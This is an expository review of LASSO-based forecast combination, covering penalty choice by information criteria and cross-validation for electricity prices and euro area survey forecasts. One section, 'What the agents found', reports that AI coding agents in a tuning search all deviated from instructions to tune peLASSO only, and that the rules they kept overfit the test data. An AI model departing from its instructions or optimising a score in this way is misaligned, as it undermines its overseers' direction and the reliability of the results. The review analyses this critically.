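The simple average is the fairer benchmark because a forecaster can compute it with almost no effort. The changes in MAE, recalculated relative to it, are as follows.

| | Germany | Nord Pool | Spain | PJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO with BIC | −5.1% | −3.8% | −4.1% | −0.3% |
| LASSO with HQC | −1.0% | +0.8% | −1.8% | +8.3% |
| LASSO with AIC | +11.0% | +11.4% | +8.7% | +22.3% |

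BIC won in all four markets, though in PJM the margin was a cent per megawatt-hour. HQC won in two and AIC in none.

BIC's advantage over the simple average was largest where the length of the history mattered most. The ex post best window beat the 728-day forecast by 12.5% in Germany, 5.0% in Spain, 3.7% in the Nordic market and 0.3% in PJM, and BIC's margins follow the same order. This is plausible because the simple average gives more weight to long histories, which hardly matters in a market where they work well. In Germany it matters a lot, and a regression can shift the weight to short histories. With only four markets, though, the ordering could be due to chance.

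The simple average beat the best single window in three of the four markets, even though that window was picked with hindsight. LASSO with BIC beat the simple average in all four.

### Six windows chosen by hand

Three of the six windows are short (56, 84 and 112 days) and three are long (714, 721 and 728 days). Uniejewski and Maciejowska took them from earlier research on electricity prices, in which Hubicka, Marcjasz and Weron recommended averaging forecasts from a few short and a few long windows. The weighted version gives more weight to the forecasts that had smaller MAEs over the past 182 days.

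Both versions did slightly better on average than the LASSO with BIC, which had all 673 forecasts to choose from. But the average gaps were only 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, and the markets split evenly, with BIC ahead in Germany and Spain and the six windows ahead in the Nordic market and PJM. This looks like a tie. Uniejewski and Maciejowska tested for significant differences between methods, but they published the p-values as a colour map and did not discuss this comparison.

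PJM is the odd case because its short histories gave bad forecasts, but an average of six forecasts with half its weight on windows of 56 to 112 days beat the longest window by 3.1%. The simple average of all the forecasts beat it by 1.1%. The errors of the short and long forecasts must have partly cancelled. The LASSO could in principle have produced the same combination, since all six forecasts were in its pool, but it had to estimate the weights and beat the longest window by 1.5%.

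The forecast combination puzzle appears here again, but only for a well-chosen subset of the forecasts. The regression beat an equally weighted average of the whole pool but not one of a sensible subset. Someone had to find that subset first, however, and it may not work as well elsewhere. Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Serafin had argued in 2020 that the six windows do not suit every electricity market and need adjusting. A forecaster with a new kind of pool has no such list to start from, and for that person the LASSO with BIC came about as close to the subset average as could be expected.

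### What a fixed penalty would have done

The study also reports the LASSO with λ held at one value for the whole test period.

| λ | Germany | Nord Pool | Spain | PJM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −7.8% | +7.5% | −7.2% | +10.5% | +0.7% |
| 0.1 | −15.7% | −10.0% | −11.6% | −1.6% | −9.7% |
| 1 | −15.5% | −11.5% | −11.4% | −2.4% | −10.2% |

A constant λ of 1 beat BIC in every market, though only by at most 0.9 percentage points. Letting λ adjust as new data arrive, which Uniejewski and Maciejowska count as an advantage of information criteria, brought no visible benefit in these results and may have done slight harm. In Germany and Spain, BIC did a little worse than both λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, as one would expect if its choices varied from day to day for no good reason.

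BIC's more modest advantage is that it found the right range of λ without hindsight. Its result was 1.3 percentage points worse than that of the ex post best λ in each market, compared with 5.9 for HQC and 16.9 for AIC. Anyone using a fixed λ has to know that 0.1 and 1 are good values and 0.01 is a terrible one. Uniejewski and Maciejowska say they set their fixed values from the literature and experience. Someone with a different pool couldn't just copy those values, because the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the data, and the paper doesn't report how the forecasts were scaled.

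### How many observations each regression had

The weights can fit the averaging window perfectly if each hour has its own set, estimated from 182 observations, but not if all hours share one set, estimated from 4,368.

The study's LASSO formula suggests separate weights for each hour. Its sum of squares runs over days and hours together, but with separate weights that sum splits into 24 regressions of 182 observations each. In the instructions for the principal-component methods, however, the hours are explicitly joined into one series with common coefficients. The version that Uniejewski and Maciejowska published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* has the same formula and does not state the number of observations for the LASSO.

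The size of AIC's errors, which were 13% to 23% larger than BIC's, also suggests that each fit used 182 observations rather than 4,368. By the approximation given earlier, ordinary least squares on all 673 forecasts with 4,368 observations should make the typical error only about 9% larger than the noise alone would. The LASSO should increase it less, because it shrinks the weights. With 182 observations, giving full least-squares weights to between 40 and 60 useless forecasts would be enough to produce an increase as large as AIC's.

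However, the calculation assumes independent errors, and a single auction sets all 24 prices for a day. If an unexpected drop in wind output pushes up prices for the whole evening, the six or seven resulting errors carry little more information than one observation. The 4,368 hourly errors therefore carry much less information than 4,368 independent errors would, and the loss from pooling could be several times larger than 9%. The formula and the size of the losses suggest that 182 is the more likely figure, but they don't confirm it.

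### Why the strictest criterion won

At this window length, BIC has the largest penalty per active forecast and AIC the smallest. On the same LASSO path, a criterion with a larger penalty per active forecast never selects more forecasts. If BIC is lower for the larger of two sets, the improvement in fit outweighs BIC's penalty for the extra forecasts, so it also outweighs the smaller penalties of HQC and AIC. For each hour and day, BIC therefore selected no more forecasts than HQC, and HQC no more than AIC. The same holds at 4,368 observations, where the penalties are in the same order.

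The ranking by accuracy is therefore a ranking by strictness. The results at fixed λ make it possible to guess roughly where each criterion ended up:

- AIC did worse than λ = 0.01 in three of the four markets. Since accuracy was already falling steeply at that value, AIC must often have gone below it.
- HQC's error lay between those for λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 in all four markets.
- BIC's error was close to those for λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

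This fits the earlier account of how AIC overfits, but it doesn't show that AIC reached a perfect fit. Losses of 13% to 23% seem small for a combination that exactly reproduces half a year of volatile prices. So the penalty grid may have ended before the fit became perfect, or AIC may have chosen a perfect fit only on some days.

HQC's 7.1% loss in PJM could come from moderate overfitting every day, or from sensible choices on most days and very poor ones on the rest. Averages over 916 days can't distinguish between the two. The difference matters to a forecaster, who can catch occasional very poor choices by checking whether the chosen λ is the smallest on the grid. Uniejewski and Maciejowska don't report the number of active forecasts, the values of λ that each criterion chose, or the two ends of the grid. Any one of these would help a lot in determining which explanation is right.

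They attribute this to the individual forecasts being highly correlated, almost collinear, which makes the LASSO sensitive to its penalty. They point to the same study's principal-component methods, which work with uncorrelated inputs and depended much less on the criterion. This suggests that the near-copies are at least part of the problem. But those methods also had only 20 inputs where the LASSO had 673, so the comparison changes both the correlation and the number of inputs.

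The PJM results differ partly because there was little room to improve on the 728-day forecast. The best single window, the simple average and the best LASSO all had errors within 3.3% of that forecast's. The potential gain (G in Elliott and Liao's formula) was close to zero, but the error from estimating weights (the second term) was not, because it doesn't shrink with the gain. That can't be the whole explanation, since AIC's error exceeded BIC's by 23% in PJM and by 13% to 17% elsewhere. Something about the American prices made overfitting more harmful, but it can't be identified from the published figures.

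The LASSO and all three criteria work with squared errors, but the study evaluates the forecasts only by MAE. In a market with price spikes, a method could do well on ordinary days and badly on the few days that dominate the RMSE. The gaps between the criteria are large enough that their ranking seems unlikely to reverse under RMSE, but BIC and the six windows are close enough that either could have the lower RMSE.

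### A study in which HQC did best

In contrast, Ziel and Weron had found that HQC gave the most accurate LASSO models on average across 12 price series, eleven of them European. They had applied the LASSO to past prices rather than to forecasts.

The models come in two forms. In the first, each hour of the day has its own regression, with 229 candidate predictors and 730 daily observations. The candidates are all the hourly prices of the past eight days, each day's lowest and highest price, the day of the week and some interactions. In the second, a single regression covers all hours, with 700 candidates and 17,520 hourly observations. HQC performed better than AIC and BIC in both.

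It is hard to tell how far ahead, because their appendix shows the comparison only in charts. They add that the pattern did not hold in every market, and mention the two Danish price zones as exceptions. They print numbers only for the HQC models. Their accuracy measure is the percentage by which a model's MAE exceeds the lowest MAE among all 58 models for the same price series, averaged across the series.

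| Model | Average excess over the best model |
|---|---|
| LASSO with HQC, separate hours | 0.6% |
| LASSO with HQC, all hours together | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Small regression designed by experts | 3.4% |
| Repeating an earlier day's prices | 47.6% |

These figures slightly overstate how well HQC does, because Ziel and Weron chose the best models of each type for their main tables using the same test data. A forecaster choosing a criterion in 2012, when the test period began, would not have had those results.

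Still, AIC and HQC plainly caused no disaster of the kind seen in PJM. The numbers of candidates and observations are the obvious reason.

| | Candidates | Observations | Candidates per observation | Best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniejewski and Maciejowska, separate hours | 673 | 182 | 3.7 | BIC |
| Ziel and Weron, separate hours | 229 | 730 | 0.31 | HQC |
| Ziel and Weron, all hours together | 700 | 17,520 | 0.04 | HQC |

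Neither of Ziel and Weron's regressions can fit the past data perfectly. Their case with separate hours is close to the mildest one in the simulations by Flynn and colleagues, where BIC selected too few variables and AICc, which is slightly stricter than AIC, did better than both AIC and BIC. Flynn and colleagues did not test HQC, but their result suggests using a penalty per variable between those of AIC and BIC, as HQC does.

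Ziel and Weron also tried the models without a penalty, which amounts to ordinary least squares on every candidate. Both versions became less accurate, but the loss was extreme only when the hours were modelled separately, and they suggest that 730 observations were too few for so many coefficients. This is consistent with the approximation used above, which puts the increase in the typical error at about 21% for 229 coefficients and 730 observations, and about 2% for 700 coefficients and 17,520 observations.

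The inputs also differ in how much they duplicate each other. Past prices overlap, but each can add information the others lack. The previous day's midnight price helps to predict the small hours, and the price a week ago reflects the weekly pattern. In the models with separate hours, the LASSO selected the midnight price every day for the first few hours after midnight, while it selected most prices from three days back less than 10% of the time. Too strict a criterion would discard weak but real information from these inputs. In the pool of 673 forecasts, dropping the 500-day window loses almost no information as long as the 499-day window stays. Leaving out too much is therefore a smaller risk, which favours a strict criterion.

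The two studies also disagree less than the names of their preferred criteria suggest, because the amount HQC adds per active input grows with the number of observations. It was 3.8 in Ziel and Weron's regressions for separate hours and 4.6 in the one for all hours together. BIC added 5.2 at 182 observations. Both studies thus favoured adding roughly 4 or 5 per active input. I would not base a rule on two studies, particularly as each tried only three amounts, but their agreement is a reason not to carry over "use HQC" or "use BIC" from one sample size to another.

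Ziel and Weron also averaged the forecasts of their two best LASSO models, one of each type, with equal weights. The average beat the better of the two in all 12 price series, by 0.3% to 1.8%, and the improvement was significant in eight. The two models process the same prices differently, and their errors apparently differ enough to make averaging worthwhile.

### Choosing the penalty for quantile forecasts

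Electricity companies often want a range of likely prices as well as a single number. Uniejewski's thesis reprints a 2021 paper with Rafał Weron, *Regularized quantile regression averaging for probabilistic electricity price forecasting*. The paper uses the LASSO penalty to turn a pool of point forecasts into forecasts of all 99 percentiles of the price. The weights for each percentile minimise a lopsided loss. For the 90th percentile, each euro by which the price exceeds the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, and each euro by which it falls short adds 0.1. The penalty is still λ Σ |wᵢ|.

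Uniejewski and Weron computed forecasts from 701 lengths of history but used only 25 of them in the combination, those from 56 to 728 days in steps of 28, because they reasoned that windows of similar length give almost identical forecasts. With 364 days in the averaging window, they had more than 14 observations per forecast, so there was no risk of a perfect fit.

They chose λ from a grid of 20 values, including zero, in two ways. One was cross-validation, with the 364 days divided into seven sets of 52. The other was a version of BIC that selects the λ with the lowest value of

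ln(total loss) + m × ln n × ln p / (2n)

where m is the number of active forecasts, n the number of days and p the size of the pool. Ordinary BIC for this loss would lack the factor ln p. With 25 forecasts the factor is 3.2, so the criterion is more than three times as strict as its name suggests. Applied to a pool of 673 and a window of 182 days, the same formula would charge about 34 per forecast on the scale where BIC charges 5.2.

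Like the extended BIC, this version imposes a larger penalty when the pool is larger, which may be too cautious when many of the forecasts are nearly identical. Thinning the pool to every 28th window addresses this duplication directly, but it requires choosing which windows to keep, a decision the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

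## Survey forecasts, equal weights and cross-validation

Survey pools are much smaller than the pool of electricity price forecasts, but their records are also much shorter. Diebold and Shin combined 23 forecasters of euro area growth using at most 20 quarters of data. Even with the λ that worked best on the test period, the LASSO was slightly less accurate than the simple average. Averaging only the few forecasters that the LASSO selected was more accurate, with an RMSE of 1.40 percentage points, against 1.50 for averaging all 23.

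### The euro area survey

The forecasts come from the European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Diebold and Shin took the 23 forecasters who answered most often between 1999 and 2016 and filled the gaps with estimates. They used the first five quarters only to estimate weights, which left 65 quarters for the test, from late 2000 to the end of 2016. For each method they tried 200 values of λ and reported the one with the lowest RMSE over the whole test period.

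| Method | Average number of forecasters | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 23 | 1.50 |
| Ridge regression | 23 | 1.51 |
| LASSO | 2.7 | 1.52 |
| Average of the forecasters selected by the LASSO | 3.0 | 1.40 |
| Best single forecaster, ex post | 1 | 1.40 |
| Median single forecaster | 1 | 1.53 |
| Worst single forecaster | 1 | 1.74 |

The gain over the simple average is about 7%, but the evidence for it is weak. The Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the errors of two methods quarter by quarter, gives a p-value of 0.15. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gain this convincing would occur by chance about 15% of the time. That figure is too favourable, because the test doesn't account for λ having been chosen with hindsight.

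In the bachelor's thesis *Combining professional forecasts*, Dijk (2020) repeated the exercise with almost the same survey data and found a gain of only 3%, from 1.54 to 1.49. The best λ kept 4.8 forecasters on average.

### Shrinking toward equality

Once the LASSO has selected a forecaster, an equal share is a better starting guess for the forecaster's weight than zero, because the survey's forecasters don't differ much in accuracy and 20 quarters provide little evidence of which ones deserve more weight. Diebold and Shin compare this starting guess to a Bayesian prior centred on the simple average.

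Their first attempt, the *egalitarian LASSO*, moves the target of the penalty from zero to 1/N:

RSS + λ × Σ |wᵢ − 1/N|

Ordinary LASSO software can solve this. The user subtracts the simple average from the outcome, runs the LASSO on the difference, and adds 1/N to every weight. Any weight the software sets to zero becomes exactly 1/N, so the method rarely drops a forecaster. On the euro area data, the best λ was so large that the combined forecast was the simple average.

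The *partially egalitarian LASSO*, or peLASSO, is meant to drop some forecasters and treat the rest nearly equally. In one step, it would minimise

RSS + λ₁ × Σ |wᵢ| + λ₂ × Σ |wᵢ − 1/k|

where k is the number of non-zero weights. This is hard to minimise because k jumps whenever a weight reaches or leaves zero. Diebold and Shin therefore split the problem in two:

1. Run the ordinary LASSO and keep the k forecasters with non-zero weights.
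2. Estimate new weights for those k forecasters, shrinking them toward 1/k.

In the second step, an egalitarian LASSO, an egalitarian ridge regression and a plain average all had an RMSE of 1.40, because the best penalty for the two regressions was strong enough to make their weights practically equal. The user can therefore skip the second regression and average the selected forecasters' predictions.

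Suppose the LASSO gives three forecasters weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and they predict growth of 2.0%, 1.6% and 1.2%. Diebold and Shin left out the intercept, so the combined forecast is just the weighted sum, 1.44%. This is below the plain average of 1.6% because the weights add up to only 0.8.

The published figures show that peLASSO improves on the LASSO because it gives the selected forecasters equal weights. The LASSO's lowest RMSE was 1.52, at λ = 0.38, so its RMSE at peLASSO's best λ of 0.21 was at least 1.52. Giving the forecasters selected at 0.21 equal weights lowered the RMSE to 1.40, a cut of at least about 8%.

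### Who was selected

The LASSO selected some forecasters more often than others who were more accurate. Of the forecasters ranked by accuracy over the whole period, it selected the 6th in 32 of the 65 quarters, the 1st in 27 and the 22nd in 25. It never selected the 2nd or the 4th.

Diebold and Shin suggest that different forecasters may be good at different times, for example in recessions or recoveries. The LASSO may also have left out the second-best forecaster because its forecasts were nearly the same as those of others already selected.

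They also note that a forecaster selected in one quarter was very likely to be selected in the next. This is weaker evidence of lasting skill than it seems, because two neighbouring 20-quarter windows share 19 quarters. Selections based on them would tend to persist even if all forecasters were equally skilled.

### Subset averages

The ex post results suggested a simpler method: pick a few forecasters directly and average them. This removes λ, though the user still has to decide how many to pick. Diebold and Shin tried three ways of picking N forecasters from the latest 20 quarters:

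- take the N forecasters with the lowest individual errors
- take the N forecasters that the LASSO selects when λ is set to leave N active
- compute the average for every possible group of N forecasters and take the group whose average did best.

| Number averaged | Lowest individual errors | Selected by the LASSO | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
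| 3 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 1.46 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Number chosen each quarter, up to 6 | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.44 |

Only the last row needs no hindsight about N. Its best entries beat the simple average by 4%, with p-values near 0.3.

The LASSO was the worst of the three selectors, which surprised Diebold and Shin, since it is the only one that measures what each forecaster adds to the others in a regression. It may have done badly partly because they did not standardise the forecasts. Without an intercept, this favours forecasters who predict large numbers, so they tend to enter early. Someone who always predicted twice the actual growth rate would enter before someone who predicted it perfectly. The LASSO corrects this as more forecasters enter, which fits the fall in RMSE from 1.56 with one forecaster to 1.45 with three.

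Searching every group is feasible here, but the computation grows quickly with the maximum group size. There are 145,498 groups of up to six forecasters, and Dijk counts 390,655 groups of up to seven. Dijk reports running times of one to two hours for groups of up to five with a single window length.

Window length mattered more than the selection method. When Diebold and Shin chose the group that had performed best over the latest two quarters instead of the latest 20, the RMSE of its average forecast fell to 1.36, the lowest of any subset average. With 40 quarters it was 1.48. A version that also chose the window length each quarter had an RMSE of 1.38, using an average of only two quarters of data and 1.4 forecasters.

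### Outcomes that nobody knew yet

That success with two quarters of data depends on information a forecaster would not have had. The survey asks for growth over the year after the latest published figure. In the first quarter of 2007, for instance, respondents predicted growth from the third quarter of 2006 to the third quarter of 2007.

The test doesn't allow for this delay. Its first forecast, for the fourth quarter of 2000, comes from the survey held in the second quarter of that year, but the weights use outcomes up to the third quarter, which had not begun when the survey was held. At every date, the three most recent outcomes in the window were still unknown when the forecasters replied.

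The simple average uses no outcomes, so it gains nothing from including outcomes that were not yet known when the forecast was made. A 20-quarter window gains a little, because 17 of its outcomes were already known. A two-quarter window consists entirely of outcomes that were not yet known.

Knowing them helps because year-ahead forecasts made one quarter apart share three of their four quarters. If each quarter brings an independent surprise of the same typical size, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.75, while errors four quarters apart are uncorrelated. The forecaster who was closest last quarter is likely to be close again, partly because both results reflect the same events. A user could wait for last quarter's figure before combining the forecasts, but by then the quarter to be predicted has already started.

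### Choosing λ by cross-validation

To use peLASSO without hindsight, a forecaster has to choose λ from the window. *Cross-validation* does this by leaving out some of the known outcomes and checking how well each λ predicts them. With 20 quarters, the *leave-one-out* version works as follows:

1. Remove one quarter and run peLASSO on the other 19 with a given λ.
2. Predict the removed quarter and record the squared error.
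3. Repeat this for all 20 quarters and average the squared errors.
4. Do the same for every λ, pick the one with the lowest average, and run peLASSO with it on all 20 quarters.

With 23 forecasters and 20 quarters, the LASSO can fit the window perfectly. As it approaches a perfect fit, the logarithmic versions of AIC, HQC and BIC fall without limit, so their penalties can't prevent overfitting. By the earlier least-squares calculation, adding useless forecasters starts to improve the score once about 10 are active under AIC, 11 under HQC and 13 under BIC. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this problem because fitting 19 quarters exactly doesn't make the error on the twentieth zero.

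Cross-validation can also score the combination that the forecaster will use. An information criterion computed on the LASSO path scores the LASSO's own shrunken weights, which peLASSO then replaces with equal weights. The best λ need not be the same for both combinations, and here the two values were 0.38 and 0.21. Scoring the equal-weight average with an information criterion would require a new count of its degrees of freedom. The average has no estimated weights, but the data determined which forecasters are in it, so neither zero nor k is the right count.

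Leave-one-out cross-validation ignores the order of time, as Dijk objects. When year-ahead forecasts overlap, the errors in the quarters on either side of the removed one contain most of the same surprises as its own error. If quarterly surprises are independent, the two neighbouring errors together explain 75% of the variance of the error left out. A combination that overfits the neighbours will then seem to predict the removed quarter well, so the procedure tends to choose too small a λ. Also removing three quarters on each side would solve this, but would leave only 13 quarters for estimation.

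*Forward cross-validation* predicts each quarter with weights fitted only to earlier quarters. With 20 quarters, it might fit the weights on the first 10 and predict the eleventh, then fit on the first 11 and predict the twelfth, and so on. This gives only 10 errors, and the early ones come from very short records. The best λ for 10 quarters may also be wrong for 20, partly because the RSS grows with the number of quarters while the penalty doesn't. When forecasts overlap, each fit should also leave out the quarters whose outcomes were not yet known when the forecast was made.

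| Method | Fits per λ with 20 quarters | Held-out errors | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information criterion | 1 | 0 | Normal, independent errors and a correct count of degrees of freedom |
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 20 | The removed quarter is independent of the others |
| Forward, from quarter 11 | 10 | 10 | The best λ for a shorter record also suits the full one |
| Last quarter only | 1 | 1 | The last quarter is typical of the next |

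The extra computation for leave-one-out cross-validation is manageable in a pool this small. With 200 values of λ and 65 test dates, it needs 260,000 fits, compared with 13,000 for an information criterion, but each fit involves only 23 forecasters and takes a tiny fraction of a second.

Too little data is the bigger problem for all of these methods. An average of 20 independent squared errors has a standard error of about 32% of its value if the errors are normal. With overlapping year-ahead errors, this rises to about 50%. Comparisons between two values of λ are more precise because the same surprises affect both, but their average squared errors often differ by only a few percent. Information criteria have the same problem, because the RSS comes from the same 20 quarters.

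### Tuning on the last quarter

In a thesis, Dijk chose λ by the error in a single quarter, the last in the window, and applied this method to growth, inflation and unemployment forecasts from the same survey. The table gives the RMSE with 20-quarter windows.

| Method | Growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| peLASSO, ex post best fixed λ | 1.49 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
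| peLASSO, λ tuned on the last quarter | 1.49 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The same, selecting with the elastic net | 1.48 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Best group of up to five forecasters | 1.55 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

These results are very good for a λ chosen on one observation. For inflation and unemployment, the tuned λ beats the best fixed λ, which is possible because the tuned λ can change every quarter. The gains over the simple average are significant for those two variables but not for growth.

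But Dijk kept the timing of the original test, so the window ended with a quarter whose outcome the respondents could not have known. The method selects the λ that did best on an error closely related to the next forecast's error. With the proper delay, the latest available error would share no quarters with the next one, and much of the advantage might disappear.

The elastic net did at least as well as the LASSO throughout this comparison. Its squared penalty lets similar forecasters enter the combination together, and it kept about seven growth forecasters, compared with six for the LASSO. This suggests the LASSO drops some forecasters who would have been worth averaging.

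### A search by AI coding agents

Diebold and Shin left open how to choose peLASSO's penalties in real time. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, gave this problem to AI coding agents, programs that write and run code by themselves. An agent could edit the script that combined the survey forecasts, but not the one that computed the RMSE over the original 65 quarters. The agent kept each edit that lowered the RMSE, undid the others, and logged every attempt.

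Three separate runs, each starting from the simple average, made 661 attempts in total and kept 149 of them. Each run used the same 65 quarters hundreds of times, so its final RMSE on those quarters benefits from hindsight, much like that of an ex post best λ. Shin therefore assembled data for 2017 to 2025 after the search had ended and tested the final rules on them. The table gives each method's RMSE divided by that of the simple average.

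| Method | 2000–2016 | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| peLASSO, λ fixed at its best value for 2000–2016 | 0.930 | 1.065 | 1.214 |
| peLASSO, best λ for each period, ex post | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.960 |
| peLASSO, cross-validated λ | 0.964 | 1.027 | 1.134 |
| Best group of up to six forecasters | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| The same, with the window length also chosen | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |
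| Run 1, final rule | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2, final rule | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3, final rule | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

The third row tests cross-validation most directly. It comes from an early stage of Run 1, which chose the largest λ whose cross-validated error was within one standard error of the lowest. This choice achieved about half of the possible gain on the old data but did worse than the simple average on the new data.

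A better tuning rule of the same kind would hardly have helped. Even the best fixed λ for 2017–2025, chosen with hindsight, beat the simple average by only 0.5%. The pandemic partly explains this small gain, since the four quarters of 2020 account for 87% of the simple average's squared error over those nine years. Without those quarters, the best λ would have beaten the simple average by 4%, but the old λ, which had suited 2000–2016, and the cross-validated one did even worse against it than they did with 2020 included.

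Shin prints 11 of the attempts from Run 3, and their results were sensitive to the details of cross-validation. Leave-one-out cross-validation with equal weights in the second step gave an RMSE of 1.47. When the agent used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose both penalties, with an egalitarian ridge regression in the second step, the RMSE was 1.96, far above the simple average's 1.50. Forward cross-validation with the adaptive LASSO gave an RMSE of 1.45, and further changes reduced this to 1.22.

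None of these 11 attempts used AIC, BIC or HQC. The agents' instructions include a log entry with an RMSE of 1.4891 for BIC, but only as an example of the format.

### What the agents found

The agents' instructions were to tune peLASSO and not to combine it with other methods, but all three agents deviated from them. Run 3 stayed closest to the instructions. Its final rule selected forecasters with the adaptive LASSO and forward cross-validation, then mixed in an egalitarian elastic net with a weight of 30%. The mixture improved the score on the old data but worsened it on the new data.

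It is uncertain whether Run 3 really failed. When Shin rebuilt the earlier data from current sources, Run 3's relative RMSE for 2017–2025 fell from 1.089 to 0.962. Revisions to past growth figures averaged only 0.08 percentage points, so a method whose ranking depends on them is fragile. The relative RMSE of the fixed λ also fell, from 1.065 to 1.021, but that of cross-validated peLASSO barely changed, from 1.027 to 1.024.

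Run 1 used *stability selection*, keeping forecasters whose coefficients stayed nonzero over a range of neighbouring λ values. This addresses the LASSO's tendency to switch between forecasters with nearly identical forecasts. It then weighted the remaining forecasters by their inverse RMSE over the latest two quarters, raised to the fourteenth power, so a forecaster with a 10% smaller RMSE got more than four times the weight.

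Run 2 dropped the LASSO. It ranked the forecasters by recent accuracy, took the median forecast of the best ones, and subtracted 80% of the latest error. This correction accounts for most of its success. Without the correction, the relative RMSE rises from 0.510 to 0.869 on the old data and from 0.811 to 0.990 on the new.

Shin attributes this to a persistent bias in the forecasts that the correction removes. It could be explained more simply by the overlap between forecasts. With a correlation of 0.75 between neighbouring errors, subtracting 80% of the previous error would reduce the RMSE to 66% of its original value. But the test uses that error before anyone could have known it. In the same simple case, the latest error available to a forecaster would be unrelated to the new one, and subtracting 80% of it would raise the RMSE by 28%.

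Both rules that held up on later data thus relied on outcomes from the latest one or two quarters. Shin used the same timing when testing them on the later data, so those tests cannot reveal this problem. The gains were also not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.18 for Run 1 and 0.13 for Run 2, though a test on 36 quarters has little power. Shin adds that the language model behind the agents may already have contained information about the later years.

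### Linear Hybrid Shrinkage

Instead of dropping forecasters outright, Schulz, Setzer and Balla, in *Linear Hybrid Shrinkage of Weights for Forecast Selection and Combination*, move their weights gradually toward zero. They start from the Bates–Granger weights, estimated from past errors, and rank the forecasters. The weights of the top k then move toward 1/k and all the others toward zero:

new weight = (1 − s) × estimated weight + s × target

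Here s runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the estimated weights are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, and the first two forecasters are in the top group. With s = 0.5 the new weights are 0.7, 0.45 and −0.15. Cross-validation chooses both k and s.

Schulz and colleagues rank forecasters by what they call "information criteria". One version uses each forecaster's mean squared error inside the window. The other uses *permutation importance*, which measures how much the combination's error grows when one forecaster's predictions are shuffled at random. Neither measure is AIC, BIC or HQC, and the paper mentions AIC and BIC only as ideas for later work.

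The comparison of the methods used 500 simulated scenarios with 8 to 16 forecasters, 30 to 70 past periods, and correlations between errors from 0.4 to 0.9. The table gives each method's mean squared error on new data, averaged over all scenarios, and the number of scenarios in which it did best.

| Method | Mean squared error | Scenarios won |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid shrinkage, ranked by error | 0.714 | 179 |
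| Egalitarian LASSO | 0.725 | 118 |
| Linear shrinkage of all weights toward equality | 0.727 | 51 |
| Hybrid shrinkage, ranked by importance | 0.729 | 25 |
| peLASSO with egalitarian ridge | 0.733 | 80 |
| Estimated Bates–Granger weights | 0.772 | 45 |
| peLASSO with equal weights | 1.231 | 0 |
| Simple average | 1.317 | 2 |

The first five methods perform similarly. The two that use exactly equal weights perform much worse, which is the opposite of what Diebold and Shin found in the survey.

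The simulated forecasters differ much more in accuracy than real ones do. In each scenario, the worst forecaster has two to five times the error variance of the best, and these differences stay constant over time. In the euro area survey, the worst forecaster's mean squared error was only about 1.5 times the best one's. The simulated errors are also independent from one period to the next, so 30 periods contain far more information than 30 quarters of overlapping forecasts. Estimating the weights is therefore worthwhile in the simulations.

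The correlation between forecasters' errors determined which kind of shrinkage worked best. With 16 forecasters and a correlation of 0.9, the egalitarian LASSO had a mean squared error of 0.43, against 0.475 for hybrid shrinkage ranked by error. The egalitarian LASSO kept the worst forecasters' negative weights, which cancel shared errors, while hybrid shrinkage moved those weights toward zero. With a correlation of 0.4, there was less shared error to cancel, and hybrid shrinkage had the lower mean squared error, 0.664 against 0.706.

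Every scenario had more past periods than forecasters. The method depends on this because it starts from Bates–Granger weights, which are not unique with 23 forecasters and 20 quarters. Schulz and colleagues suggest trying other starting weights, which a user with a large pool would have to do.

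## Changing the inputs or the penalty to make the choice matter less

On the 673 electricity price forecasts, the LASSO lowered the MAE by an average of 9.7% with BIC but raised it by 6.0% with AIC, with HQC in between. Uniejewski and Maciejowska tried *LASSO principal component averaging* (LPCA), which condenses the forecasts into 20 uncorrelated series and applies the LASSO to those. It lowered the MAE by 10.3% with BIC, 10.1% with HQC and 10.0% with AIC.

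### How LPCA works

A *principal component* is a weighted sum of the original series. The first component captures as much of their variation as one series can. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. When the series are nearly identical, a few components contain almost all of their information.

For each new day, the computer

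1. takes every hour of that day and of the past 182 days, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the 673 forecasts for that hour
2. subtracts the mean from each forecast and divides by the standard deviation, and does the same to the actual price where it is known
3. extracts the first 20 principal components of the standardised forecasts
4. fits the LASSO to the standardised prices, with the components as inputs, at each of 20 values of λ
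5. chooses λ by AIC, BIC or HQC
6. predicts the standardised price for each hour of the new day, multiplies it by that hour's standard deviation and adds the mean back.

All 24 hours share one set of weights, so the regression has 4,368 observations for 20 inputs.

Subtracting the mean makes LPCA shrink toward the simple average, whereas the plain LASSO shrinks toward zero. If every component has zero weight, the predicted standardised price is zero (leaving the intercept aside), and the last step returns the mean of the 673 forecasts. The PJM results show this limit, since LPCA with λ fixed at 0.1 changed the MAE by −1.149%, exactly as the simple average did.

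The same step also keeps the combined forecast at the right level. Let μ be the mean of the forecasts for one hour, and let cᵢ be the total weight that forecast i receives through the components. The standard deviation cancels, and without an intercept

combined forecast = μ + Σ cᵢ(fᵢ − μ)

The weight on forecast i is then 1/N + cᵢ − c̄, where c̄ is the average of the cᵢ. These weights sum to one at every λ, so a strong penalty doesn't pull the forecast below the level of the target the way it can with the plain LASSO.

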